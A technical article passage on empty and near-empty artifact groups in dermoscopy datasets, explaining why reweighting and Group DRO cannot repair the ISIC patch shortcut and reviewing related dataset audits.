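# Empty and near-empty artifact groups in dermoscopy and medical imaging datasets

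## What artifact groups are and how group-robust training uses them

Many photographs of benign moles in the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin lesion images, show a round or oval colored patch on the skin beside the mole. In the versions of the archive that researchers have examined, no photograph of a malignant lesion shows one. A classifier that outputs "benign" whenever a picture contains a patch is therefore right on all of those pictures. In a clinic, the same classifier would miss a melanoma with a patch beside it.

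The images come from dermoscopy, in which a clinician examines the skin through a magnifying lens with its own light. The lighting reduces surface glare and reveals colors and structures that the naked eye misses. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) gathers these images from clinics and publishes them with their diagnoses. The task here is to classify a single image as benign or malignant. Missing a melanoma is much worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to a biopsy.

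An artifact is anything visible in a medical image that is not part of the body or disease being assessed, such as a sticker, a ruler or a text label. (Papers on ISIC call the colored patch a bandage, a band-aid, a sticker or a color chart.) Most artifacts are harmless to a classifier. A ruler that appeared equally often beside benign and malignant lesions would carry no information about the diagnosis, so relying on it would not help the classifier during training. An artifact becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the dataset but not in the setting where the classifier will be used.

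There is some direct evidence that classifiers use this shortcut. In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary classifier on ISIC images and applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. Their example shows the classifier associating the colored spot with the benign class. A single heat map illustrates this association without measuring it, but it is consistent with what the numbers in the dataset suggest.

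### Groups, and two reasons for a zero

A group is the set of all images that share a class and an artifact status. Two classes and one artifact make four groups, and the training images that Goel and colleagues used fall into them like this:

| | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,062 | 7,420 |
| Malignant | 1,843 | 0 |

The bottom right cell is an empty group because it has no training images, although such images could occur in practice. A near-empty group has a few training images, but too few to estimate or reduce its error reliably. The bottom right cell is also empty in that study's validation and test sets, so they can't be used to measure a model's error on this group.

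A cell can be empty by chance. If one malignant lesion in a thousand had a patch beside it, a sample of 1,843 malignant images would contain no patch about 16% of the time, but further collection from the same clinics would eventually find one. A cell can also be empty because of how the data were collected. If every photograph with a patch came from one clinic that photographed only harmless moles, another ten thousand images from that clinic would leave the count at zero. This is a structural zero. Statisticians often reserve that term for combinations that cannot occur at all, but here it means a combination that can occur and is missing only because of how the data were collected.

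The count alone does not show whether the zero is structural or due to chance. About 48% of the benign training images have a patch. If patches appeared on malignant lesions at the same rate, the probability of finding none among 1,843 would be less than 10^-500, so patch and diagnosis are certainly not independent in this collection. The true rate among malignant lesions at the source could still be either exactly zero or very small, and determining which requires information about where the photographs came from. The difference matters because collecting more data from the same source can fill the group only if the rate is above zero.

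Most research on shortcuts has studied a milder situation, in which the rare groups are small but not empty. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where about 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them. The rest are on land and serve as counterexamples to the rule "water means waterbird". *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) states as part of its set-up that all groups are present in the training, validation and test images. WILDS, a collection of benchmark datasets for studying distribution shifts, separates subpopulation shift, where training and test domains overlap and only their proportions differ, from domain generalization, where the test domains never appear in training. Malignant lesions with patches fall between these categories, because the training data contain many malignant lesions and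 many patches but never both in the same image.

### Ordinary training and reweighting

Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$; it is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, minimizes the average loss over all $N$ training images:

$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

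Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $\hat{L}_g$ is the average loss within that group. On the right-hand side, each group's loss is weighted by the group's size, so in the table above the two benign groups get 89% of the weight and the malignant images get 11%. A classifier can therefore do badly on a small group and still have a low average loss.

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a factor that depends on its group. How large the factor should be depends on how often each group occurs in training and how often one expects it in use, as *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) describes the method. If the aim is for all $G$ groups to count equally, each should have a share of $1/G$ where it now has $n_g/N$, and the ratio of the two is the group-balanced weight:

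$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\, n_g}$$

With these weights, the objective becomes the plain average of the group losses, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \hat{L}_g(\theta)$. For the ISIC training images, the weights are about 0.72 for benign without a patch, 0.78 for benign with a patch and 3.13 for malignant without a patch. For malignant with a patch, the formula divides by zero because the group has no images, so $G$ has to count only the groups that have images, three in this case.

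A method closely related to reweighting discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On these data, it would leave 1,843 images in each of the three non-empty groups. Including the fourth group, which is empty, would mean discarding every image.

### Group DRO

An equal average can still hide one bad group behind two good ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took the worst group itself as the thing to minimize. Their method is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO:

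$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

The name comes from a more general idea, in which one trains against the worst member of a whole set of possible test distributions. In Group DRO the set consists of every mixture of the groups, in any proportions $q_g$ that are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,\hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

The two expressions are equal, because the worst mixture always puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. The second form is easier to optimize, since the proportions can move gradually during training while a hard choice of the worst group would jump about. Sagawa and colleagues start from a set of group weights $q$ and repeat four steps:

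1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with equal probability, and draw an image from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of the current loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

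For example, if three groups have equal weights and current losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.5, one update with a step size of 1 changes their weights from a third each to about 0.18, 0.16 and 0.66. This step size is unrealistically large, but it makes the change easy to see. The next parameter updates depend mostly on the third group's loss. As that loss falls, the group's weight grows more slowly, and a group that now has a higher loss can overtake it in weight.

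This procedure cannot use an empty group, because step 1 has no image to draw from it. One published implementation, the file *algorithms/groupDRO.py source*, handles this case explicitly by giving groups that are absent from training an initial weight of zero. Each update only multiplies the weight, so it stays at zero until training ends. The maximum in the objective is taken only over the groups that have images. Whether a better choice of weights could get around this would have to be settled by a proof.

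These methods work, often very well, when every group has at least some images. Sagawa and colleagues compared them on Waterbirds, on CelebA (celebrity faces, with hair color as the label and gender as the shortcut) and on MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, where words like "never" hint at a contradiction). The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent. For reweighting, they sampled each group equally often, which has the same aim as multiplying the losses.

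| Dataset | Images in smallest training group | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Fifty-six photographs of waterbirds on land were enough to raise worst-group accuracy by more than 27 points. Reweighting came close to Group DRO on the two image datasets and did slightly worse than ERM on the sentence dataset. Reweighting and Group DRO also differ in theory. When the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed set of weights has the Group DRO solution among its minimizers. This need not hold for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give a two-example, non-convex case where Group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

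These results depend on two conditions, and both matter for ISIC. First, large networks can fit their training images perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has no worst group to prioritize. On CelebA, with standard settings, Group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO outperformed ERM only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping early. Second, they chose those settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Someone training on ISIC can measure validation accuracy for three groups, but the fourth has no validation images.

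### Worst-group accuracy

The usual yardstick for all these methods is worst-group accuracy, which some papers call robust accuracy. One computes the share of correct answers separately in each group of the test set and reports the lowest:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g\,:\,m_g > 0} \frac{c_g}{m_g}$$

where $m_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$ and $c_g$ the number of them that the classifier gets right. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe it as performance under the most extreme mixture, the one that consists entirely of the worst group. That reading makes it sound like a guarantee, and when the test set contains every group it is close to one.

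The condition $m_g > 0$ is easy to overlook. Accuracy on a group without test images is zero divided by zero, so the minimum skips that group. Goel and colleagues report a robust accuracy on ISIC of 65.59% for ERM and 64.97% for Group DRO. Both numbers are identical to the accuracy on the malignant class, and since no malignant test image has a patch, they measure how often the classifier recognizes a malignant lesion without one. Missing a third of the cancers is a poor result, and it is not apparent from the ERM classifier's AUROC (a common summary of how well it ranks malignant above benign), which is a respectable 92.48. But the patch causes a different failure. A classifier could call every patched melanoma benign without changing its worst-group accuracy on this test set.

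Researchers have therefore had to study the empty group in several ways. Counts of images per group show that a particular version of a dataset has the gap, but not that any classifier exploits it. Proofs establish what a training objective can and cannot do about the gap on any dataset, as long as their assumptions about the classifier hold. Tests on edited images add a patch to a malignant lesion or remove one from a benign lesion to measure how a trained classifier responds to the artifact, but the classifier may respond to traces of the editing instead. Retraining experiments change the images or the loss and compare the resulting classifiers. They provide the evidence on remedies, but if the group is also empty in the test set, they too must use edited images. Benchmarks with a group removed start from a dataset that has all its groups, and leave one out of training but keep it for testing.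 This provides real test images, but the experimenters created the gap themselves.

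## Dataset audits: where an artifact occurs with only one class

Two other teams have counted patches in the ISIC archive, and both found them only on benign images, as Goel and colleagues did. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) used 21,654 images with a definite diagnosis and reported patches on about half of the benign ones. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) gave an exact figure for a slightly later download.

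| Images | Benign | of these with patch | Malignant | of these with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, training | 15,482 | 7,420 | 1,843 | 0 |
| Same, validation | 1,970 | 936 | 204 | 0 |
| Same, test | 1,921 | 895 | 239 | 0 |
| Same, all three splits | 19,373 | 9,251 | 2,286 | 0 |
| Rieger and colleagues | 19,372 | about half | 2,282 | 0 |
| Nauta and colleagues | 19,298 | 8,973 | 2,506 | 0 |

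The zeros are close to being one observation reported three times, and they describe the archive as it stood around 2020 and 2021. The totals of Goel and colleagues differ from those of Rieger and colleagues by one benign and four malignant images, so both teams almost certainly worked from nearly the same download. Nauta and colleagues fetched their images with the code that Rieger's team had published.

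The patch counts differ a little more, 9,251 against 8,973. Part of the difference may come from how the teams found the patches. Rieger and colleagues split each image into regions of similar color and flagged those whose average color was far from a typical light skin tone. Nauta and colleagues reused the resulting outlines and noticed that some did not cover the whole patch. This method can miss pale patches entirely, but it would have to miss a great many to affect the conclusion. If the 2,506 malignant images were a random sample from their sources, finding no patches among them would put the patch rate at those sources below about 0.12%, with 95% confidence.

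### A study of children's moles

Whether this zero is structural depends on who took the photographs and why. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues trace the patches to SONIC, a dataset from a study of nevi (ordinary moles) in children. By their count, SONIC supplied over 9,000 of the first 10,000 images in the archive. Many SONIC images show a mole with a large colored patch beside it.

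The study was designed to photograph moles, and melanoma is very rare in children, so nearly all of its images were bound to be benign. This explains the empty group, and more photographs from the same study would almost certainly not have filled it.

The sizes also fit. Goel and colleagues have 9,251 patch images in total, and SONIC has somewhat more than 9,000 images. The patch group in the table may therefore simply be the SONIC collection, in which case the label records where an image came from. Reimers and colleagues write that SONIC images "often" contain patches, which implies that some don't, so some images in the "patch" group would have no patch. The lower count of Nauta and colleagues, which is based on outlines of visible patches, would be consistent with that, but also with a detector that missed a few hundred.

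It is less clear what the patches were. Goel and colleagues call them bandages, Rieger and colleagues call them band-aids, and Nauta and colleagues call them color calibration charts, which are objects of known color used to correct a photograph's colors later. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) call them adhesive markers and tell their annotators to recognize one by its uniform, saturated color and its sharp, regular edge. The last description seems the most plausible. A calibration chart would normally show the same reference colors every time, whereas these patches are plain and vary in color from image to image. A bandage would normally cover a wound, and these lie next to an intact mole. This is an inference from appearance, and the study's own protocol would be better evidence than any of the four names.

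The gap matters more in practice if the patches are bandages than if they are research markers. Any clinic that takes biopsies uses bandages, so a classifier could easily be given an image of a melanoma with one beside it. A marker that one research project used to track children's moles might never appear in a clinic. Nauta and colleagues warn about the first situation, in which a malignant lesion is photographed with a patch before anyone knows the diagnosis.

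### What else the patch stands for

If one study supplied nearly all the patches, the patch is only the most visible of several differences between those images and the rest. The patients were children, and the study presumably had its own cameras, lighting, staff and way of framing pictures. A model could use any of these differences as a shortcut to "benign", and all of them would remain after the patch was removed from the image.

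There is some evidence that classifiers can pick up such differences. Reimers and colleagues tested whether a classifier's output still varies with a given feature among images that share a diagnosis. They ran three statistical tests for each feature and took the majority result. By this measure, 20 of the 23 classifier outputs they examined varied with age, even though the classifiers received only pixels, where age can show through signs such as body hair. To check the method, they also tested four features that should carry little or no information. Of these, only the image's position in the archive passed, for two outputs of a single classifier. Images from one source are numbered consecutively in the archive, so this classifier seems to respond to the source. Both tests used images from HAM10000, a collection from other clinics, so they show what classifiers can detect in a skin image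 but do not measure the effect in SONIC.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, come closer to the patches themselves. They trained separate networks to detect each of seven artifacts, once on whole images and once on images in which a black box hid 90% of the pixels. The numbers are AUROC in percent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Artifact | Whole image | 90% hidden |
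|---|---|---|
| Hair | 94.0 | 79.3 |
| Ink markings | 97.8 | 81.4 |
| Ruler | 98.2 | 88.1 |
| Patch | 98.2 | 97.9 |

Hiding most of the picture with a box made every artifact except the patch harder to detect. The simplest explanation is that a large, bright object near the edge still shows in the strip around the box. There may be other explanations, since Bissoto and colleagues found that their networks treated images with patches as similar even where the box hid the patches. They attributed this to a shared position in the left part of the frame.

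This means the "malignant with patch" group in the two-by-two table could be defined in two ways. It could contain adult melanomas photographed in an ordinary clinic with a colored patch beside them, or melanomas photographed like the moles in SONIC, on young skin and with the same equipment. Both groups are empty. A classifier that relies on the patch alone would fail on both, while one that relies on the whole look of a SONIC image might do well on the first and fail on the second. Most tests in the literature paste a patch onto an existing melanoma image, so they examine only the first.

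### Which ISIC releases contain patches

The ISIC Archive is a growing collection from which its maintainers have drawn many separate releases, although papers often refer only to "the ISIC dataset". The sizes in this table come from the archive's collection list.

| Release | Images | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 challenge, all parts | 2,750 | present |
| 2018 challenge, tasks 1 and 2, training | 2,594 | present |
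| 2018 challenge, task 3, training | 10,015 | no count in these audits |
| 2019 challenge, training | 25,331 | present |
| 2020 challenge, training | 33,126 | no count in these audits |
| 2024 challenge, training | 401,059 | no count in these audits |

The evidence for "present" comes from three groups. Reimers and colleagues state that the 2017 and 2019 challenge data contain SONIC-like images. Bissoto and colleagues annotated patches by hand in the 2018 training images for tasks 1 and 2. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues show examples from 2019.

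None of these releases can have the same proportions as the full archive download. The 2017 data have 2,750 images, so most of SONIC's 9,000 cannot be among them. The finding that almost half of the benign images have a patch applies only to the roughly 21,700 diagnosed images that the three teams downloaded. It is out of date for the archive as a whole, because the 2024 training set alone is more than forty times as large as the patch group. A complete download today would have patches on a small percentage of benign images. Adding other benign images lowers that percentage but does not add any malignant images with patches.

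The 2019 release does not quite fit the SONIC explanation. Reimers and colleagues retrained the classifier that won that year's challenge, and they list its three training sources as HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK. The archive describes HAM10000 as coming mainly from Vienna and Queensland, and BCN20000 as coming from a hospital in Barcelona. SONIC isn't on the list, but patches appear in the 2019 images. Perhaps some SONIC images came in with the third source. Perhaps another clinic also used colored markers, which would be consistent with Reimers and colleagues' statement that patches occur "especially" in SONIC. In that case, the fact that SONIC studied children would not guarantee an empty group in the 2019 data, and the images would have to be counted to find out.

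### Annotated datasets without a table by diagnosis

Two projects have done most of the work needed for such a count. Bissoto and colleagues hand-labeled seven artifacts in the 2,594 images from the 2018 challenge and in 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The artifacts were dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. The Atlas images have no patches, so they can't help fill the empty group for training or testing.

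They did not publish the number of images in each group. Instead they give a chart of correlations between each artifact and the diagnosis, describe these as modest, and suggest that networks may combine many weak cues or pick up differences that people can't see. Both suggestions are reasonable. But a modest correlation does not rule out an empty group. For two yes-or-no variables, the Spearman correlation they used is the same as the phi coefficient, and when no malignant image has the artifact it reduces to

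$$\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where $m$ is the share of images that are malignant and $p$ the share that have the artifact. For Goel and colleagues' training images this gives −0.30, although the artifact rules out malignancy completely. Take a release in which 20% of the images are malignant and 5% have a patch, with the same empty group, and the value is only −0.11. Most people would call that a weak correlation and move on.

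Rulers, by comparison, appear in both classes. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors tend to place a ruler next to lesions they have found to be cancerous, to show their size. In what they call a very rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measure. At these rates, their dataset would have about 300 malignant and 970 benign images with a ruler, and all four groups would contain hundreds or thousands of images. The phi coefficient is about 0.10, nearly the same size as in the imaginary release with the empty group.

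Rulers and patches otherwise differ in how reliably they predict the class. The chance that a lesion is malignant rises from about 10% to 23% when the image contains a ruler. A network can gain a little from that, and Rieger and colleagues saw signs that theirs did, but a network that treated every ruler as a sign of cancer would be wrong on about three in four ruler images. The benign ruler images in the training data count against that rule. Because rulers in ISIC are unbalanced between the classes but occur in both, reweighting can use the existing images. The patch occurs with only one class, so a network that predicts that class whenever it detects a patch is right every time. An audit needs the image counts for all four combinations of artifact and class to distinguish these cases, because a correlation is not enough.

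DermArtifactDB, published in October 2026, is much larger. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labeled the same seven artifacts in 20,211 images: 19,000 from ISIC 2019, 1,011 from Derm7pt (drawn from the same Atlas) and 200 from PH2, a collection from a Portuguese hospital. Two automatic methods, one built mainly from hand-designed detectors and the other a neural network, labeled each image independently. Where their labels differed, a computer vision researcher and a dermatologist decided. The labels apply to whole images, so they record whether a patch is present but not its location or size.

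The differences between the three sources are striking.

| Artifact | ISIC 2019 | Derm7pt | PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 56.8% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Gel bubbles | 37.2% | 76.2% | 34.0% |
| Dark corners | 32.7% | 1.7% | 92.0% |

Dark corners are almost universal in one of the PH2 and Derm7pt collections and almost absent from the other. Merging the two collections to get more training data would also teach a network to tell them apart by this artifact. If the collections had different shares of melanoma, dark corners would become a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis.

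The paper reports how common each artifact is and how often pairs of artifacts occur together, but its tables do not break these counts down by diagnosis. In a few cases, the totals alone show that a group is nearly empty. Only 3 of the 200 PH2 images have ink markings, so either the benign or the malignant class has at most one such image. Only 16 PH2 images lack dark corners, so at least one class has at most eight of these images. Both groups are too small to estimate an error rate from.

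For everything else, the missing table would be easy to produce. The labels carry the original image identifiers, and the source collections publish a diagnosis for each image, so it's a matter of joining two files. Three things would need care:

- **Coverage.** Gómez-Martínez and colleagues describe their 19,000 ISIC 2019 images as the complete set, but the archive lists 25,331 for training and 8,238 for testing. A zero among the labeled images would leave thousands unexamined.
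- **False labels.** Among 4,000 malignant images, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would put four patches in a group that has none. When the annotators checked 3,990 decisions on which the two automatic methods had agreed, they corrected 110, or 2.8%, and 71 of those were false alarms.
- **Differences between artifacts.** Most of the corrections concerned gel bubbles, dark corners and hair. For patches the two automatic methods disagreed on just 4 of the 19,000 ISIC images, and the two annotators agreed perfectly on the patch decisions they reviewed. The methods disagreed on 1,268 images for rulers. A zero for patches would therefore deserve more trust than a zero for most other artifacts, although someone should still look at every malignant image that carries a patch label.

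### Chest X-rays

A well-known artifact in chest X-rays is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The drain is clearly visible on the image, so a classifier can rely on it to detect pneumothorax. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so they have the least need for the classifier.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines chest drains in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of more than 100,000 images. The collection labels pneumothorax but not drains, so a radiologist marked the drains by hand in the test images positive for pneumothorax and found them in about 80%. The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

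The groups here are unbalanced, despite the large effect. About a fifth of the pneumothorax images show no drain, and these are real X-rays of the patients whose pneumothorax the classifier is most likely to miss. The team could therefore measure the gap directly, without editing any images. Reweighting could in principle help too, but only after someone has marked the drains, because a training method otherwise has no groups to weight. In ISIC, by contrast, the group that matters has no images, although the conspicuous patches make the groups easy to label.

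Early collections of COVID-19 X-rays had a more severe problem. Few hospitals had released images of infected patients, so researchers took positive images from one source and negative images largely from another, often a collection that predated the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers on data assembled this way. Their AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The regions that influenced the output included the letters radiographers use to mark left and right, and the edges of the picture.

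Treating the source as the artifact again gives four groups. In the COVID-19 collections, two of them are empty or nearly empty, positive images from the negative source and negative images from the positive source. ISIC lacks only one group, malignant images with a patch. It has thousands of benign images without a patch, and a classifier must use the lesions to distinguish these from the malignant images. In the COVID-19 collections, a classifier could label almost every training image correctly by recognizing the source, without learning anything about the disease.

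## Theory: why reweighting and Group DRO cannot repair an empty group

A weight changes how much an image counts during training, but not the image or its label. We can therefore determine without an experiment what reweighting can do about melanomas with patches.

### Weights and the support of the data

Training with weights is equivalent to training without them on a different distribution. If images come from a distribution $P$ and image $z$ gets the weight $w(z)$, then, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, the weighted loss is the ordinary expected loss under a distribution $Q$ with

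$$Q(z) \propto w(z)\,P(z)$$

Wherever $P$ is zero, $Q$ is zero too, for any finite weight. Write $b$ for benign and $m$ for malignant, with 1 for images that show a patch and 0 for images that don't. In the training data of Goel and colleagues, the share of malignant lesions among images with a patch is, after reweighting,

$$Q(m \mid \text{patch}) = \frac{w_{m1}\, n_{m1}}{w_{m1}\, n_{m1} + w_{b1}\, n_{b1}} = \frac{w_{m1} \cdot 0}{w_{m1} \cdot 0 + w_{b1} \cdot 7{,}420} = 0$$

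Multiplying the weight of every malignant image by a million would make almost the whole reweighted dataset malignant, but this share would still be zero.

The group-balanced weight $N/(G\,n_g)$ makes the problem easy to miss until a group has no images. If the data contained a single malignant patch image, its weight would be about 4,300, a quarter of the total. Without that image, there is no loss for the weight to multiply.

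In general, reweighting can reach only distributions whose support (the combinations of image and label that have nonzero probability) lies within that of the training data. Jo and colleagues apply this to a large family of robust training methods, which guard against every distribution within a certain f-divergence of the training data. (f-divergences, such as the KL divergence, measure how much two distributions differ.) Because a training set is finite, these methods can only reweight the images in it, so replacing Group DRO with another method of this family would not help.

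Jo and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distributions considered can then include images that are close to the training images but were never taken. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also uses this distance, on the grounds that earlier methods assume each group's distribution can be estimated accurately from the training data. Both proposals allow for variation around groups that have images. Jo and colleagues set the allowed variation for a group to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, which is again undefined when $n_g$ is zero.

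The variation allowed around melanomas without patches could in principle include melanomas with patches, since Jo and colleagues measure distance between the network's internal representations and only forbid changing the label. But in a network that relies on the patch, adding one moves the representation a long way, so the radius would have to be large. A radius that large would also admit many other changes, including melanomas altered until they look like ordinary moles. Someone would have to specify which change to allow, and the training data do not contain that information.

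In causal inference, the same condition is called positivity, or overlap. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, an analyst can weight each patient by the inverse of the probability that a similar patient received the same treatment. This requires every kind of patient to have had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If nobody over 80 received it, the weight for treated patients over 80 is one divided by zero. The analyst can then restrict the conclusion to patients up to 80, or use a model to extrapolate to older ones. In ISIC, the diagnosis corresponds to the patient's age and the patch to the drug. The equivalent choices are to refuse images with patches, or to assume something about how patches look beside a melanoma.

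### A classifier that exploits the gap at no cost

One can also argue about classifiers directly, which covers Group DRO as well. Take any classifier $h$ and build a second one, $h^*$, from it:

$$h^*(x) = \begin{cases} \text{benign} & \text{if } x \text{ shows a patch} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two classifiers give identical outputs on images without a patch, so they make the same errors there. $h^*$ is always right on benign images with a patch. Therefore, $h^*$ makes no more errors than $h$ in any of the three filled groups. However, $h^*$ is always wrong on malignant images with a patch, which form the empty group.

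So $h^*$ does at least as well as $h$ on every objective that is computed from the errors of the filled groups and never falls when one of those errors rises. These objectives include the maximum and every weighted average with non-negative weights, such as the plain average. The group error rates for $h$ in this table are invented, and the image counts come from Goel and colleagues.

| | $h$ | $h^*$ |
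|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch (8,062 images) | 12% | 12% |
| Benign, patch (7,420) | 8% | 0% |
| Malignant, no patch (1,843) | 20% | 20% |
| Malignant, patch (0) | 22% | 100% |
| Average over all training images | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Equal average of the filled groups | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| Worst filled group | 20% | 20% |
| Worst of all four groups | 22% | 100% |

ERM and reweighting both favor $h^*$. Group DRO ties the two classifiers because the worst filled group is the one without patches. If $h$ had misclassified 25% of the moles with patches, its highest error on any filled group would have been 25%, compared with 20% for $h^*$, and Group DRO would also have favored $h^*$. No choice of error rates makes any of these objectives favor $h$.

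A validation set with the same empty group gives the same ranking, so tuning does not reveal the problem either. Sagawa and colleagues say in the notes to their code that they could balance the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set because they had composed the images themselves. They could not generate extra images for the rare groups in their other datasets.

The argument also holds for losses, as long as $h^*$ gives "benign" at least as high a probability as $h$ did whenever there is a patch. The argument requires a network that can recognize patches. The patch detector of Bissoto and colleagues was very good but not perfect, so a real network could come close to $h^*$ without matching it. If the network mistook a melanoma without a patch for one with a patch, its loss would increase.

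This does not prove that training ends at $h^*$. A classifier that ignores patches can also fit the data well, and the outcome depends on the network, its starting point and the regularization. But the labeled images can only favor the shortcut. More images from the same source would favor it more strongly, because every lesion with a patch in that source is benign, which makes $h^*$ correct there.

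### How the Group DRO weights develop

Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so one might hope that they end up somewhere useful. If the algorithm updates every group at each step, the weight of group $g$ after $T$ steps is

$$q_g^{(T)} \propto q_g^{(0)} \exp\Big(\eta_q \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_g^{(t)}\Big)$$

where $\ell_g^{(t)}$ is the group's loss at step $t$. A group's weight thus depends on the sum of its losses so far. Benign images with patches are easy to classify by the patch alone, and their loss falls early. Suppose it settles at 0.02, while benign images without patches stay at 0.30 and malignant ones at 0.50. With a step size of 0.01 the weights develop like this:

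| Steps | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 500 | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 12% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 98% |

These losses are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. The malignant group's loss would fall as its weight grew, until the two groups without patches were roughly in balance. The patch group's weight would stay small as long as its loss remained the lowest. Training would then rely almost entirely on images without patches, which can improve how the classifier judges lesions but can't correct the effect of patches because they contain none.

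A small model makes this precise. Let the classifier compute the log-odds of malignancy as

$$f(x) = b + u\,s(x) + v\,a(x)$$

where $s(x)$ scores the lesion's appearance, $a(x)$ is 1 if there is a patch and 0 otherwise, and training sets the numbers $b$, $u$ and $v$. Only images with a patch affect the gradient for $v$, and all of them are benign. With the usual log loss, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = q_{b1}\,\bar{p}_{b1}$$

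where $\bar{p}_{b1}$ is the average probability of malignancy that the classifier gives to moles with patches. Both factors are positive, so every gradient step lowers $v$. Shrinking the group's weight slows the decline, but no positive weight reverses it. Once $v$ has reached −5, a melanoma that the classifier would give a 95% probability of malignancy gets only 11% when it has a patch beside it.

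A penalty on large parameters can pull $v$ back toward zero, and Group DRO may then have an advantage over reweighting. Under ERM, or any fixed positive weights, lowering $v$ always reduces the loss on moles with patches, so the best penalized value of $v$ is below zero. Group DRO ignores these moles as long as their loss is below that of the worst group. If this already holds at $v = 0$, zero is the best value, because any other value adds to the penalty without lowering the maximum group loss.

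In this model, Group DRO with a penalty would learn to ignore the patch because the penalty shrinks every parameter not needed to fit the worst group, whether or not it corresponds to an artifact. The result may not hold for a neural network, which has no single parameter for patches that a penalty could set to zero.

Group DRO software must handle groups without images. *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO* keeps their weight at zero throughout training. GOOD, a library for testing methods under distribution shift, computes weights only for groups that have examples in the current batch. Both choices in effect run the method on the three groups that have images. A program could instead start the empty group at a quarter of the weight and record its loss as zero. With the losses in the table above, its weight would fall to 0.6% after 1,000 steps. The group would contribute no gradient in the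 meantime because it has no images.

Sagawa and colleagues also propose a version that emphasizes small groups by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, the best setting they show for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 2 for a single image. For an empty group the addition is infinite, so that group would always have the worst loss and the objective would be infinite for every classifier.

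### Subsampling, last-layer retraining and learning from mistakes

The same support argument applies to subsampling, which *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* presents as the sampling counterpart of weighting. After subsampling, every remaining image with a patch is still benign.

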